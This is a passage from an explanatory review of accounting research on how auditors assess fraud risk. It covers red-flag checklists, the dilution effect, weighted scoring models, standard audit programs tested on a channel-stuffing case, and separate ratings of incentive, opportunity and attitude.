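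Eilifsen and colleagues give two explanations. One is that people judge by resemblance. An auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a fraudulent company, and each detail that doesn't match makes the client look less like the picture. The other is that experiments partly create the effect, because participants assume that a researcher would not mention a fact unless it mattered. Experience seems to help. In a 1999 experiment by Shelton, irrelevant facts diluted the judgments of senior auditors but not those of managers and partners. However, partners at several large firms told Wood that seniors often fill in the fraud questionnaire and propose the initial rating.

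Wood suspected that a checklist would strengthen the effect, because a list of red flags effectively describes a typical fraudulent company and invites auditors to match the client against it. She recruited 140 seniors from four large firms, averaging 38 months' experience, and gave them a case about a small publisher of college textbooks. In the high-risk version, much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers drew salaries and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Half of the auditors also read six facts that partners and managers had rated as irrelevant to fraud, such as the lost holiday and a lower property tax bill. About half completed a questionnaire with 19 yes-or-no items. Everyone then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher).

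| Version | Questionnaire | Telling facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| High risk | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | +0.53 |
| Low risk | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | −0.76 |
| Low risk | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | −0.24 |

Averaged over the two versions, the irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors who used the questionnaire by 0.63 points and raised the ratings of those who didn't by 0.15. The difference is significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), and Wood concludes that the questionnaire impaired judgment. Contrary to her expectation, the auditors without a questionnaire showed no significant dilution.

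The same table also contains evidence in the questionnaire's favor. Given only the relevant facts, users rated the high-risk company 1.42 points above the low-risk one, while non-users rated it 0.46 above. With the irrelevant facts added, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.23. Users distinguished the two companies better in both conditions, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. A rough calculation from Wood's means and standard deviations gives this advantage a t-statistic of about 1.6, against 1.77 for the dilution result, and neither would reach the usual 5% threshold on a two-tailed test. So the questionnaire may have helped auditors tell risky clients from safe ones while also making them more easily distracted by irrelevant facts. It probably helped because it listed the two things that made the high-risk company risky, control by a small group and unrealistic sales incentives.

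### Asking for frequencies instead of percentages

One proposed remedy is for auditors to express the risk as a count ("10 fraudulent clients in 1,000") instead of the equivalent percentage ("a 1% chance of fraud"), because people tend to reason better with counts. Eilifsen and colleagues had some participants work in percentages and others in counts. Each participant estimated the likelihood of fraud after reading three telling signs of it, then again after reading three more facts with little or no value as evidence.

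The first experiment used 108 graduate auditing students, 70 of them practicing auditors. When the extra facts were favorable to the client, estimates given as percentages fell by about 25 points and estimates given as counts fell by about 8. When the extra facts were neutral or unfavorable, the format did not significantly affect the revisions. Favorable facts matter most in practice because a manager who is hiding something has a strong incentive to supply them.

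The second experiment, with 110 participants and more plainly irrelevant facts, gives the remedy less support. After reading favorable facts, participants working in percentages raised their estimates by 0.9 points, and those working in counts lowered theirs by 0.5. Eilifsen and colleagues regard this as consistent with the first experiment, but dilution means that estimates fall, and both changes were smaller than one point.

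Overestimation was a much bigger error than dilution. The case gave a base rate of 1%, which by Bayes' rule makes the probability of fraud about 8%. In the first experiment, before participants had read any irrelevant facts, their estimates missed that figure by an average of 54 points when given as percentages and 29 when given as counts. The 8% leaves out the three telling signs, so the right answer was somewhat higher, but probably not 60%. For these participants, the favorable facts partly corrected a large overestimate. An auditor who learned to ignore irrelevant facts but neglected the base rate would still overestimate the probability of fraud.

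### Weights and a rule for combining them

A scoring formula replaces the auditor's mental averaging with arithmetic. Bell and Carcello (2000), in *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting*, used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each flag $x_i$ takes the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula multiplies each flag by a weight $b_i$, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

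$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When a flag with weight $b_i$ is present, it multiplies the odds of fraud by $e^{b_i}$. Independent flags multiply the odds in the same way, but here researchers estimate all the weights together from audits with known outcomes. The weights therefore reflect overlap between flags. If two flags nearly always appear together, the second adds little to the prediction. An irrelevant fact gets a weight near zero, so it cannot dilute the effect of the relevant flags.

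Bell and Carcello used 77 audits of companies that committed fraud and 305 of companies that did not. Their final model includes a weak control environment, rapid growth, inadequate or inconsistent profitability, managers who put undue emphasis on meeting earnings projections, managers who lied to the auditors or were overly evasive, and whether the company was public or private. It also has an interaction term, an extra weight that applies only when a weak control environment and an aggressive attitude to financial reporting occur together.

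An example with invented weights shows why this differs from counting ticks. Suppose a client with no flags has odds of fraud of 0.01. Rapid growth multiplies those odds by 2, weak controls by 3 and lying by 10. An aggressive attitude doubles them, but only if controls are weak.

| Flags present | Ticks | Odds of fraud | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive attitude | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Rapid growth, weak controls | 2 | 0.01 × 2 × 3 = 0.06 | 5.7% |
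| Aggressive attitude, weak controls | 2 | 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06 | 5.7% |
| Managers lied | 1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 9.1% |

The riskiest client here has one tick, and so does the safest.

Bell and Carcello's model assessed risk significantly more accurately than practicing auditors had on the 77 fraud cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs on the honest companies, so its advantage did not come merely from rating every company as riskier. Eilifsen and colleagues note that Bell and Carcello found pay linked to recorded performance, high management turnover and misstatements in the previous audit not very predictive, though standards or auditors cite all three.

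The model's advantage is probably smaller in use than in the study. According to Tseng and Chang, the 77 frauds came from an earlier survey that asked partners about frauds they already knew of. "Managers lied to us" is easy to report after a fraud has come to light and much harder to know while planning the audit. Fraud cases also made up 20% of the sample. A firm where 2% of clients commit fraud would have to divide the model's odds by about 12, which turns a score of 50% into one of about 7.5%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of clients, but uncorrected scores would cause many false alarms.

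Tseng and Chang built a similar model from 45 audits of fraudulent clients and 206 of honest ones at large firms in Taiwan, starting from the SAS 82 risk factors. Their model did better than the auditors on both kinds of client. It has the same hindsight weakness, since managers and partners were looking back as much as ten years.

The form of the formula may not matter much. *Rule based fuzzy reasoning system for assessing the risk of management fraud* (1997) replaced the regression with a set of rules, using flags that Bell and colleagues had earlier found significant, and got similar results on the same data. Later researchers have stopped using auditors' checklist answers. In *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, a model using raw figures from the accounts predicted fraud better than one using financial ratios chosen by experts, and a machine-learning method did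 better still.

### Whether auditors use the score

A fraud risk score helps only if the auditor uses it. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared auditors who had no aid, a checklist, a logistic model that suggested an assessment, or an expert system that worked through the case in a dialogue with the user. Auditors with the logistic model distinguished levels of fraud risk better than those with the checklist or no aid. Auditors with the expert system did better still and were more consistent in the audit actions they chose afterwards.

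Hayes reports that the checklist had no rule for combining its items. According to Hayes, Eining and colleagues think the expert system succeeded because its dialogue engaged auditors, which made them rely on its output. This explanation is plausible, but the expert system differed from the model in more than its use of dialogue. If its advice was also better, some of the gain did not come from reliance.

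Other experiments that Hayes reviews still give reasons to take auditors' reliance on aids seriously. In a 1997 experiment by Boatsman and colleagues, auditors tended to ignore the aid's recommendation once there were penalties for bad decisions. In Davis (1998), participants judging whether a company was likely to survive ignored a statistical model but partly relied on a checklist with a combining rule, which they could easily verify. Auditors who have to use a formula may also manipulate it. When Kachelmeier and Messier made auditors use a formula to set sample sizes, the auditors chose a size first and then worked backwards to inputs that produced it. A fraud score would be just as easy to manipulate, since changing one doubtful "yes" to "no" may be enough to avoid extra work.

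### Faults of the list and faults of the missing weights

Weights solve some of the problems in Pincus's experiment. They stop a trivial item from counting as much as a serious one, and they stop three symptoms of the same bad year from counting three times. But they can't make up for signs missing from the form, and a scored model covers fewer signs than most checklists. Bell and Carcello's final version, for example, uses only a handful of factors. Any list or model drawn from past cases also reflects only frauds that were discovered. If a new scheme leaves none of the usual signs, a weighted form will miss it just as an unweighted one would, though its low score will look more precise than a column of "no" ticks.

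Yes-or-no answers are a problem on both kinds of form. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* argues that flags are matters of degree, so a scale suits them better than a checkbox. If an auditor ticks "yes" for both slightly aggressive and absurd sales targets, the difference between them is lost, and weighting the answers can't restore it.

There is still a reasonable case for a plain list. Loebbecke and colleagues' 1989 survey of audit partners found that most auditors see too few frauds to learn the signs from experience, and a list at least tells a junior what to look for. Pincus's questionnaire users were more complete and more uniform, though uniformity is only a modest benefit because auditors can agree and all be wrong. A completed form also documents the auditor's work, but its value in court is uncertain. Tseng and Chang cite a 2002 study by Lowe and colleagues in which decision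 aids could help or hurt auditors' legal position, depending on how reliable the aid was and how auditors used it.

Lists may work better for groups. In *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, Alon and Dwyer (2010) found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on it less. Perhaps the members used the list as a reminder and weighed the factors in discussion.

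A firm can also keep the list and change how the answers become a rating. It can rate incentive, opportunity and attitude separately before forming an overall view. Wood suggests either having the senior fill in the form and a more experienced manager make the judgment, or having the form produce a score. Letting the manager judge takes little extra effort and is supported by Shelton's evidence that managers resist dilution. The score needs weights, which a firm can estimate only if its auditors have answered the same questions, in the same way, about many honest clients and a fair number of fraudulent ones. A firm that wants to replace its checklist with a formula therefore has to fill in the checklist carefully for some years first.

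## The 2004 test of a risk checklist and a standard audit program

Pincus measured how a questionnaire affected auditors' ratings of fraud risk, but a better rating helps only if the auditor then chooses tests that could expose the fraud. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, studied both steps. They gave 69 auditors a written case about a company that had committed fraud and asked them to rate the risk and design an audit program. One group had a risk checklist that followed the categories in SAS 82, one had a standard audit program to work from, one had both, and one had neither. The groups averaged about 17 people.

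### A fraud inside a sales campaign

The fraud was a real one that the SEC had described in a 1997 order, *In the Matter of Bausch & Lomb Incorporated*, against the contact lens maker and three individuals. In a related complaint, the SEC (1997) alleged that a regional sales director had given certain distributors the right to return lenses and had told others to do the same. Because of this right, the company may have recorded the sales too early.

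Simon later adapted the case, and his version shows how much evidence an auditor had. In it, a company called Precision Equipment makes medical measuring instruments. It has met or beaten its sales goals for 12 quarters in a row, and half of its top managers' pay comes from bonuses and stock options. Customers are moving from its older analog instruments to digital ones, a market it entered late. In November it asks its distributors to take set quantities of the analog instruments. They sign promissory notes, and the company expects to receive about 70% of the price in one payment the following June. It raises credit limits for 11 distributors. Several others have no room for the goods, so the company arranges warehouses. The campaign adds $22 million to revenue and $9.2 million to profit before the year ends, and the auditor's threshold for a material misstatement is $8 million.

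Accountants call this channel stuffing, in which a company pushes more goods onto its distributors than they can sell and books the sales early. If the company bills for goods it still holds, that is a bill-and-hold sale. The ratios in the case are also a clue. Precision takes an average of 74 days to collect what customers owe, up from 58 a year earlier, yet it still sets aside only about 4% of that money for bad debts.

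Much of the rest is reassuring. The managers have a good reputation, seldom leave, and cooperate when the auditor finds errors. The directors meet regularly, and the controls over routine sales are effective.

### How Asare and Wright scored the plans

Because the audit programs would not be carried out, Asare and Wright judged them by counting how many procedures each auditor had planned from a list of those that would be effective against this particular fraud. A panel of experts had validated the list. According to Simon, auditors planned an average of 2.64 of these procedures.

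Under this benchmark, auditors get credit for well-aimed tests, which they would not under a count of planned hours, but they lose nothing for wasted work. An auditor who plans three good tests and 15 pointless ones scores the same as one who plans only the three good ones, though the second has far more time to do them properly.

The auditors also rated how necessary it was to consult a fraud specialist, and the average was 5.24 on a ten-point scale. In Simon's adapted wording, the partner in charge of the audit wants the auditor's opinion, and a specialist with long experience of fraud is available. As Simon points out, the question attaches no cost to consulting the specialist. On a real audit the specialist's time reduces the firm's profit, so the answers probably overstate how often auditors would consult one.

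### Lower ratings, weaker tests and more calls for help

Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without it. Since the company was fraudulent, Asare and Wright concluded that the checklist was associated with a less effective diagnosis. Pincus had found the same in her study of a fraud case 15 years earlier.

The contents of the list may explain part of this. SAS 82 listed more than 40 risk factors, according to *CFO* magazine. The audit researcher Mark Zimbelman complained in a BYU News article, *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*, that firms' checklists made auditors focus too much on executives' attitudes and character. Precision's managers come out well on questions of that kind. Only one of the 27 red flags in Simon's version plainly describes the November campaign, which is significant, unusual or highly complex transactions close to the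 year end. An auditor with the list can tick that item and move on to tax havens, but without it might have spent longer asking why a distributor would buy goods it has no room to store.

At the next step, auditors with a standard audit program designed less effective tests for this fraud than auditors without one. They were also no more willing to consult a specialist, so they did not make up for the weaker plan that way. A ready-made program covers what usually goes wrong with sales and looks complete, which probably tempts auditors to edit it instead of asking how this particular company might commit fraud.

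Auditors who thought fraud likely did not plan a larger number of effective procedures than auditors who thought it unlikely. They did express a stronger wish to consult a specialist, which Asare and Wright count as one benefit of a good risk assessment.

Simon found the same link to consultation among 85 auditors. Those who rated fraud risk ten points higher on a 100-point scale scored about six points higher, on average, on a 100-point scale of willingness to consult. The auditor's employer mattered more. Auditors from the four largest firms scored about 31 points higher than those from a regional firm, a gap that would match a 53-point difference in the risk rating. Large firms have more specialists to consult, and their staff may be more used to consulting them.

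SAS 99, in the text archived by the PCAOB, lists assigning people with specialized skill as a possible response to fraud risk. This response is only as good as the tests the specialists choose. Boritz, Kochetova-Kozloski and Robinson (2015), in *Are Fraud Specialists Relatively More Effective than Auditors at Modifying Audit Programs*, suggest that specialists may be able to make up for auditors' difficulty in turning risk factors into a plan.

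Firms could require consultation whenever auditors rate fraud risk as high, but *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (2008) reports that a consultation requirement can create incentives that bias the risk assessment. An auditor near a deadline has a reason to rate the risk "moderate" if a "high" rating would mean a compulsory meeting.

### What one planning exercise can settle

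Every auditor in the experiment saw a fraudulent company, so the results can't show whether the checklist helps a firm tell risky clients from safe ones. Wood's results weakly suggested that it might. The Precision fraud was also a poor fit for the checklist because its signs lay mostly in one transaction. A checklist would probably be better at flagging a company run by a domineering chief executive with a record of securities violations.

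The result on standard programs is similarly limited because Asare and Wright scored the plans against one fraud, whereas firms write standard programs mainly to catch ordinary mistakes, which are more common. An auditor who starts from a blank page may plan better tests for channel stuffing but forget to check that the invoices add up. The experiment therefore gives firms good reason to worry about relying on standard programs where fraud risk is high, but little reason to abandon them elsewhere.

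The score also doesn't measure how often auditors would detect the fraud. If each effective test independently had a 50% chance of exposing it, going from two effective tests to three would raise the chance of detection from 75% to 88%, while going from none to one would raise it from zero to 50%. A small difference in average scores could therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on how many auditors had no effective test.

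With only 69 participants, the study could have missed a link between ratings and tests by chance. A study of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33, but less than a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Among Simon's 85 auditors, the correlation between the overall rating and the number of effective tests was −0.01, which in a sample that size makes a true correlation much above 0.2 unlikely. There may be a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

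### More of a test, or a different test

Auditors can respond to risk by changing the extent of their tests (examining more items) or their nature (gathering another kind of evidence). Some frauds can be detected only by changing the nature of the tests.

Suppose a company records 10,000 sales in a year, 20 of them fictitious. The managers entered all 20 in the last week, among the 400 sales recorded that week, and forged a shipping document for each. In the usual test, the auditor picks recorded sales at random and matches each to its shipping document. The auditor could instead ask each customer whether it bought the goods. Assume that the auditor never spots a forgery and that customers answer truthfully.

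| Test | Sales tested | Chance that the sample includes a fictitious sale | Chance that the test exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to shipping document | 50 at random | 10% | 0% |
| Match to shipping document | 200 at random | 33% | 0% |
| Ask the customer | 50 at random | 10% | 10% |
| Ask the customer | 50 from the last week | 94% | 94% |

An auditor who quadruples the sample does four times the work and often selects a fictitious sale, but the document attached to it is convincing. Sampling from the last week doesn't help either if the auditor still only matches documents. The chance of detection is high in the last row because the auditor checks something other than whether documents match, and does so on the right sales.

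A larger sample helps when the test can detect the problem. If the 20 bad entries were sales that a clerk had billed by mistake when nothing had shipped, matching 200 documents instead of 50 would raise the chance of finding at least one from 10% to 33%. Auditors see many more mistakes than frauds, so they learn from experience that bigger samples are a sensible response to risk.

Asking Precision's distributors only whether they bought the instruments would not uncover the problem. They exist and did order the goods, so they would truthfully confirm the sale. The auditor needs to ask whether they can return the goods and whether they have sold any, and then check payments and returns after the year end.

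### The same gap before and after SAS 82

Other studies suggest that the gap is not limited to the Precision case. Zimbelman (1997), in *The Effects of SAS No. 82 on Auditors' Attention to Fraud Risk*, examined the separate assessment of fraud risk that is central to the standard. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, auditors need not express this risk as a percentage or as high, medium or low.

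In Zimbelman's experiment, as Simon describes it, auditors who assessed the risk of misstatement from fraud separately from the risk of error paid more attention to information about fraud, which is what supporters of the separate assessment wanted. But when auditors saw a higher risk of fraud, they did more of the same kinds of tests.

Auditors might have needed time to learn the new standard, so Glover and colleagues (2003) examined how planning judgments had changed since SAS 82 came into force. Simon groups their result with Zimbelman's, saying that a higher risk of fraud led auditors to do more testing but not to choose different or more effective tests. The two studies share an author, Zimbelman, but Asare and Wright, working separately and with another measure, also found that a high risk rating did not improve the tests.

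Evidence from audit files is more favorable. Mock and Turner (2005), in *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact*, examined 202 clients of three large firms over two years of audits under SAS 82. Auditors had adjusted their plans because of fraud risk in 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's. The adjustments included changing the nature, extent or timing of tests, assigning more experienced staff, and adding or dropping procedures.

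These changes followed the risk factors that teams had documented. This is consistent with the experiments, because Mock and Turner counted any change, such as adding a senior to the team or sampling more invoices, whereas Asare and Wright asked whether the tests would be effective against the fraud. In most of the audits the team changed nothing, which may be right for low-risk clients.

A later survey also found that auditors respond to risk mostly by adding people. Albring, Beasley and Watts surveyed 83 experienced auditors at 21 firms, each of whom described a recent audit, and discussed the results in the *Journal of Accountancy* article *Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (2020). The teams had tested the accounts in response to all but two of 156 risks. But only 41% of respondents had changed their overall approach, and Beasley said that changes in personnel outweighed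 changes in procedures. Teams did more for fraud risks than for others, particularly by adding unpredictable tests. Nearly all the risks had also appeared in the previous year's audit, so some teams may already have had suitable tests in place. Beasley worried that auditors get used to a risk that has never caused trouble.

### Seniors who raised the sample size

*How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous, 2011) examined what auditors change when they become more worried about fraud. The 54 participants were audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of the work on an audit, and they had more than three years' experience on average. According to a summary by Goizueta Business School (2012), they designed an audit program for a client's revenue. The case again came from an SEC enforcement release. It involved channel stuffing and bill-and-hold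 sales to a small group of distributors, and it contained enough signs for an auditor to guess the scheme and test for it.

The researchers told one group that the results of testing the client's controls were not yet available. They told the other group that the tests had found a material weakness (a serious fault) in the controls over how the client recorded revenue. They also described the weakness, which was unrelated to the fraud.

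The seniors who knew of the weakness rated the risk of fraud higher and saw more need to consult a risk management partner. They also made significantly more changes to the program, but most were indiscriminate increases in sample size, which were no more effective at finding the fraud and made the program less efficient. Hammersley and colleagues judged these programs lower in quality than the other group's.

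The weakness could have misled a careful auditor too. An auditor who learns of a fault in recording revenue should test for its consequences, and such tests are useless against channel stuffing only because the researchers made the two unrelated. But few of the seniors tried to aim their tests at any specific risk, so the experiment shows more than that they followed a false lead. Hammersley and colleagues concluded that seniors had learned to respond to risk with bigger samples, but not how to respond "when targeting of specific transactions is necessary".

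Hammersley and colleagues also caution that the seniors worked alone. In practice, a worried senior tells a manager or partner, who may know a better test, so much depends on whether the senior passes on a specific suspicion or only a high risk rating.

### A rating does not locate the fraud

Zimbelman explained the gap by suggesting that auditors may not know how to change their tests to catch fraud. Simon's explanation is that an auditor who distrusts the managers can rate the risk as high without any idea of how they might be cheating, and a high rating alone isn't enough to choose a test.

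Simon tested this by asking auditors to rate the overall risk of fraud at Precision, list the specific ways managers might be committing it, and name up to three tests for each. On average, the auditors listed about two frauds that matched the real scheme and two that didn't. Each matching fraud was associated with about 0.8 more effective tests, after allowing for experience and other differences between the auditors. Each fraud that didn't match was associated with about one more ineffective test. The overall risk rating made no significant difference.

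Part of this comes from the form, which let auditors write up to three tests for each fraud they listed, so those who listed more frauds would write more tests. But the share of tests that were effective also rose, by about six percentage points for each matching fraud, which the form doesn't explain. The auditors who understood the scheme may also have been better auditors in general, since Simon did not assign their insights at random. The evidence still favors asking auditors to name a suspected fraud over asking them only to rate the risk.

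Auditors who know a suitable test may still not use it, because they usually start from last year's plan. *Audit plans and fraud risk* reports an experiment in which auditors considered revising such a plan for a client whose file contained signs of fraud. Some decided for themselves and others advised a colleague. Without a prompt to try something unconventional, the deciders kept last year's plan. With the prompt, they adopted the unconventional plan whether or not the risk of fraud called for it. The advisers weighed the question more deliberately. Telling auditors to vary their tests can therefore produce changes unrelated to the risk, while asking a colleague what they would do takes only a conversation and might produce a better plan.

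SEC accounting staff have pointed to the same weakness in real audits, where PCAOB inspectors found that some teams' tests did not specifically address the fraud risks. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) tested two remedies in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*: group discussion, and planning around what a dishonest manager would expect the auditor to do.

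## Rating incentive, opportunity and attitude separately

Hoffman and Zimbelman wanted auditors to choose better tests. Other researchers have worked on the fraud risk assessment that comes first, asking auditors to rate each part of the fraud triangle before rating the client as a whole. *Audit and fraud risk assessment methods and their implications on audit planning* (Szívós, 2016) points out that ISA 240 requires an assessment but offers no ready-made method, so auditors usually give a single intuitive rating.

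### The worry about likeable managers

When auditors give fraud risk a single rating, one strong impression can determine it. Auditors deal with the client's managers in person but read about loan conditions in a contract, so if the managers seem honest, the auditor may discount incentives and opportunities that would look alarming at another company. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004) report in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors’ Sensitivity to Fraud Cues* that practitioners and regulators had this concern. In *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning*, Fortvingler and Szívós cite a 2001 study by Shelton and colleagues as evidence that auditors may concentrate on attitude and neglect the other two conditions.

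More direct evidence comes from *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, an experiment that varied how likeable the client was. Professional auditors judged how likely fraud was, then judged how strongly each of ten statements pointed to it. They thought fraud less likely when they liked the client. Some auditors knew in advance that they would have to explain their judgment, which reduced the effect only for those who had assessed fraud risk before. Among auditors without that experience, liking the client changed how they read statements about the managers' character and attitudes, but not the other statements.

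That last result is a good argument for separate ratings. If liking managers distorts only the evidence about them, an auditor who rates incentive and opportunity separately from attitude should be able to keep that bias out of those two ratings. When rating attitude, the auditor is still entitled to use a record of honest dealing as some evidence, but that record is easy to confuse with a pleasant manner, which is not evidence.

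### One client rated both ways

Suppose a building-supplies company has to repay a bank loan at once if its annual profit falls below $5 million, and its draft accounts show $5.1 million. The finance director can post journal entries without approval. The managers have been courteous for six years and have corrected every error the auditors found.

An auditor who gives a single rating for fraud risk may think first of how honest the managers seem and settle on 3 out of 10. If the auditor first rated incentive at 8, opportunity at 8 and attitude at 2, an overall rating of 3 would look odd beside the two 8s, and a reviewer would probably ask about it.

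The auditor still has to get from three ratings to one, and the method doesn't settle how. The average here is 6 and the highest is 8. Fortvingler and Szívós describe a formula that Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2009, which multiplies the parts as probabilities:

$$FR = RI \times RA \times RO \times RSP$$

$RI$, $RA$ and $RO$ are the risks from incentives, attitude and opportunities. $RSP$ is the risk that special tests for fraud fail to find it, and $FR$ is the risk of fraud that remains after those tests. For the building-supplies company, the product of the first three risks is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the auditor will accept an $FR$ of 0.05, $RSP$ can be as high as 0.39, so the tests need a 61% chance of finding a fraud. If the auditor knows little about the managers' attitude and sets $RA$ at 0.5, the product rises to 0.32 and the tests need an 84% chance.

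So under this formula, a client that has been courteous for six years gets noticeably weaker tests. A low attitude rating is the least reliable of the three because attitudes are so hard to observe, yet it cancels most of the effect of the other two when the ratings are multiplied.

### More sensitive, but only to reassuring signs

Wilks and Zimbelman tested separate ratings on 52 practicing audit managers. Some rated incentive, opportunity and attitude before giving an overall rating, and the others gave only the overall rating. The client's managers appeared to have a good attitude, while the incentives and opportunities indicated either a high or a low risk of fraud.

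As hoped, the managers who rated separately were more sensitive to incentives and opportunities, but only when those cues suggested low risk. When the cues suggested high risk, both groups were equally sensitive. Invented ratings on a ten-point scale show the difference between this result and the result that would have eased the worry.

| How auditors rate | Weak incentives, few opportunities | Strong incentives, easy opportunities | Gap |
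|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Separate ratings, the result regulators would want | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate ratings, the pattern in the experiment | 2 | 6 | 4 |

An auditor in either of the last two rows is twice as sensitive to the cues as one in the first. But standard-setters were concerned about clients with charming managers, strong incentives and weak controls, and separate ratings made no difference to how auditors judged those clients. They changed the judgment of clients with charming managers and little to worry about, which is nearly the opposite of what standard-setters wanted.

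The result could still be useful, because most clients are honest and an auditor who recognizes the safe ones can spend the hours elsewhere. But lower ratings also carry a risk. An experiment described earlier found that auditors who expect little fraud are less skeptical during testing.

Wilks and Zimbelman examined possible explanations for the one-sided effect. Both groups were equally sensitive to alarming cues, perhaps because both took them seriously. A company $100,000 away from default may worry an experienced manager without any prompting, in which case the original concern was exaggerated. Or both groups may have discounted the cues by the same amount. An auditor who rates incentive and opportunity 8 and attitude 2, then averages the three, has let the good attitude lower the overall rating to 6, and might have reached 6 without rating them separately.

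Another possibility involves attribution, one of the paper's keywords, which is how people explain conduct by character or by circumstances. Auditors may see good behavior under heavy pressure as stronger proof of honesty than good behavior when nothing is at stake. If so, a strong incentive improves their opinion of the managers even as it raises the risk. Separate ratings wouldn't obviously help with that.

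### Do later experiments agree?

Nine years later, Favere-Marchesi (2013) gave 60 audit managers a similar task in *Effects of Decomposition and Categorization on Fraud-Risk Assessments*, and the results looked better. When attitude suggested low risk, managers who rated the three parts separately responded more to changes in incentives and opportunities. They also saw significantly more need to revise the audit plan and to increase the extent of testing.

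The first finding fits Wilks and Zimbelman's, since the gap between safe and risky clients can widen because safe clients look safer or because risky clients look riskier. The second is harder to reconcile with theirs. If separate ratings only made safe clients look safer, auditors who used them should, on average, have seen less need to change the audit plan, but they saw more.

The results may differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Wilks and Zimbelman compared separate ratings with an overall rating. Favere-Marchesi's comparison group sorted the risk factors into categories without rating each category. If sorting alone makes auditors less responsive, for instance because they treat it as filing rather than judgment, separate ratings will look better than sorting even if they are no better than an overall rating.

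*Effects of Fraud-Triangle Decomposition on Sensitivity and Quality* (Khani and Sakeni, 2020) compared all three groups in one experiment with 77 senior auditors in Iran. Separate ratings varied with the level of fraud risk, but they did not differ significantly from overall ratings. This would be expected if the comparison group explains Favere-Marchesi's result, but the experiment had only about 13 auditors in each of its six groups and could easily have missed a real difference.

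Khani and Sakeni also compared the auditors' ratings with those of experts, and the auditors who gave one overall rating came closest to the experts. This raises doubts about separate ratings, because most of the other experiments measure only how sensitive auditors are to cues, and an auditor can react strongly to a cue and still end up further from the right answer.

The strongest evidence for separate ratings seems to come from Hungary, where Fortvingler and Szívós gave 55 auditors a version of the Precision Equipment case. The high-risk version kept the bonuses and the suspicious sales campaign. In the low-risk version, managers earned a base salary and the auditors read less about the campaign. Auditors using the traditional method did not rate the two versions significantly differently. Those who rated incentive, opportunity and attitude separately gave an average fraud risk of 0.488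 to the high-risk version and 0.115 to the low-risk one.

Some of that gap may come from multiplying the ratings. The study used the multiplying formula to tell auditors whether they needed special tests. If the averages are also products of three ratings, they correspond to individual ratings of roughly 0.79 in one version and 0.49 in the other. An auditor who changed a single overall rating by the same amount would show a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.37, and would rate the low-risk client 0.49, which does not sound very low. The size of the gap is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that auditors using the traditional method barely distinguished the two versions.

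The better ratings did not lead to better plans. Auditors who saw a higher risk wanted a forensic expert more and budgeted more hours, especially for managers. But whatever the risk, they mostly kept the standard tests or enlarged the sample. Fortvingler and Szívós think the auditors lacked knowledge of fraud tests more than awareness of the need for them. Favere-Marchesi's managers wanted to increase the extent of testing, so they too may have had larger samples in mind rather than different tests.

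The benefits of separate ratings may also depend on who gives them. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, who work for the company they examine. Separate ratings did not affect them as they had affected external auditors, and did not bring the expected benefits. The internal auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, so they gave lower ratings when reporting to the committee, and rating each factor separately does not remove that motive.

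### Rating likelihood and size separately

Auditors can also split a risk by rating the likelihood and size of a misstatement separately. Auditing standards recommend this, but it seems to have a drawback when assessing fraud. In *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments*, Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found that among 101 experienced auditors, those who rated likelihood and magnitude separately were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than those who gave a single rating.

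Here is one way this could happen. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 4% chance that managers have invented a customer, which would overstate profit by $50 million, and a 50% chance that a careless stock count has overstated it by $2 million. The expected overstatement is $2 million for the invented customer and $1 million for the stock count. An auditor who rates each risk as a whole may be alarmed by the $50 million, but one who must first rate its likelihood as low may then consider the assessment mostly done. In the experiment, the overall ratings of auditors who split the judgment did follow their likelihood ratings more closely.

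Two follow-up experiments with students, in settings unrelated to auditing, produced the same drop in concern about high-risk events. The students also rated low-risk events lower, which the auditors had not done.

The lower concern may not be a mistake. Fraud is rare, and participants in Eilifsen and colleagues' experiments had badly overestimated its probability. The auditors who split the judgment also gave more coherent ratings. But a scheme that is unlikely at any one client can still be the most important risk in the audit. *How Fraud Risk Decomposition Affects Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments*, a summary for practitioners (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2020), presents the lower concern as a possible unintended consequence of the standards.

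They also found that assessing likelihood and magnitude separately reduced the influence of emotional reactions on high-risk judgments. This could help auditors resist a manager's charm, but alarm is an emotional reaction too, and the method seems to have reduced it in this study.

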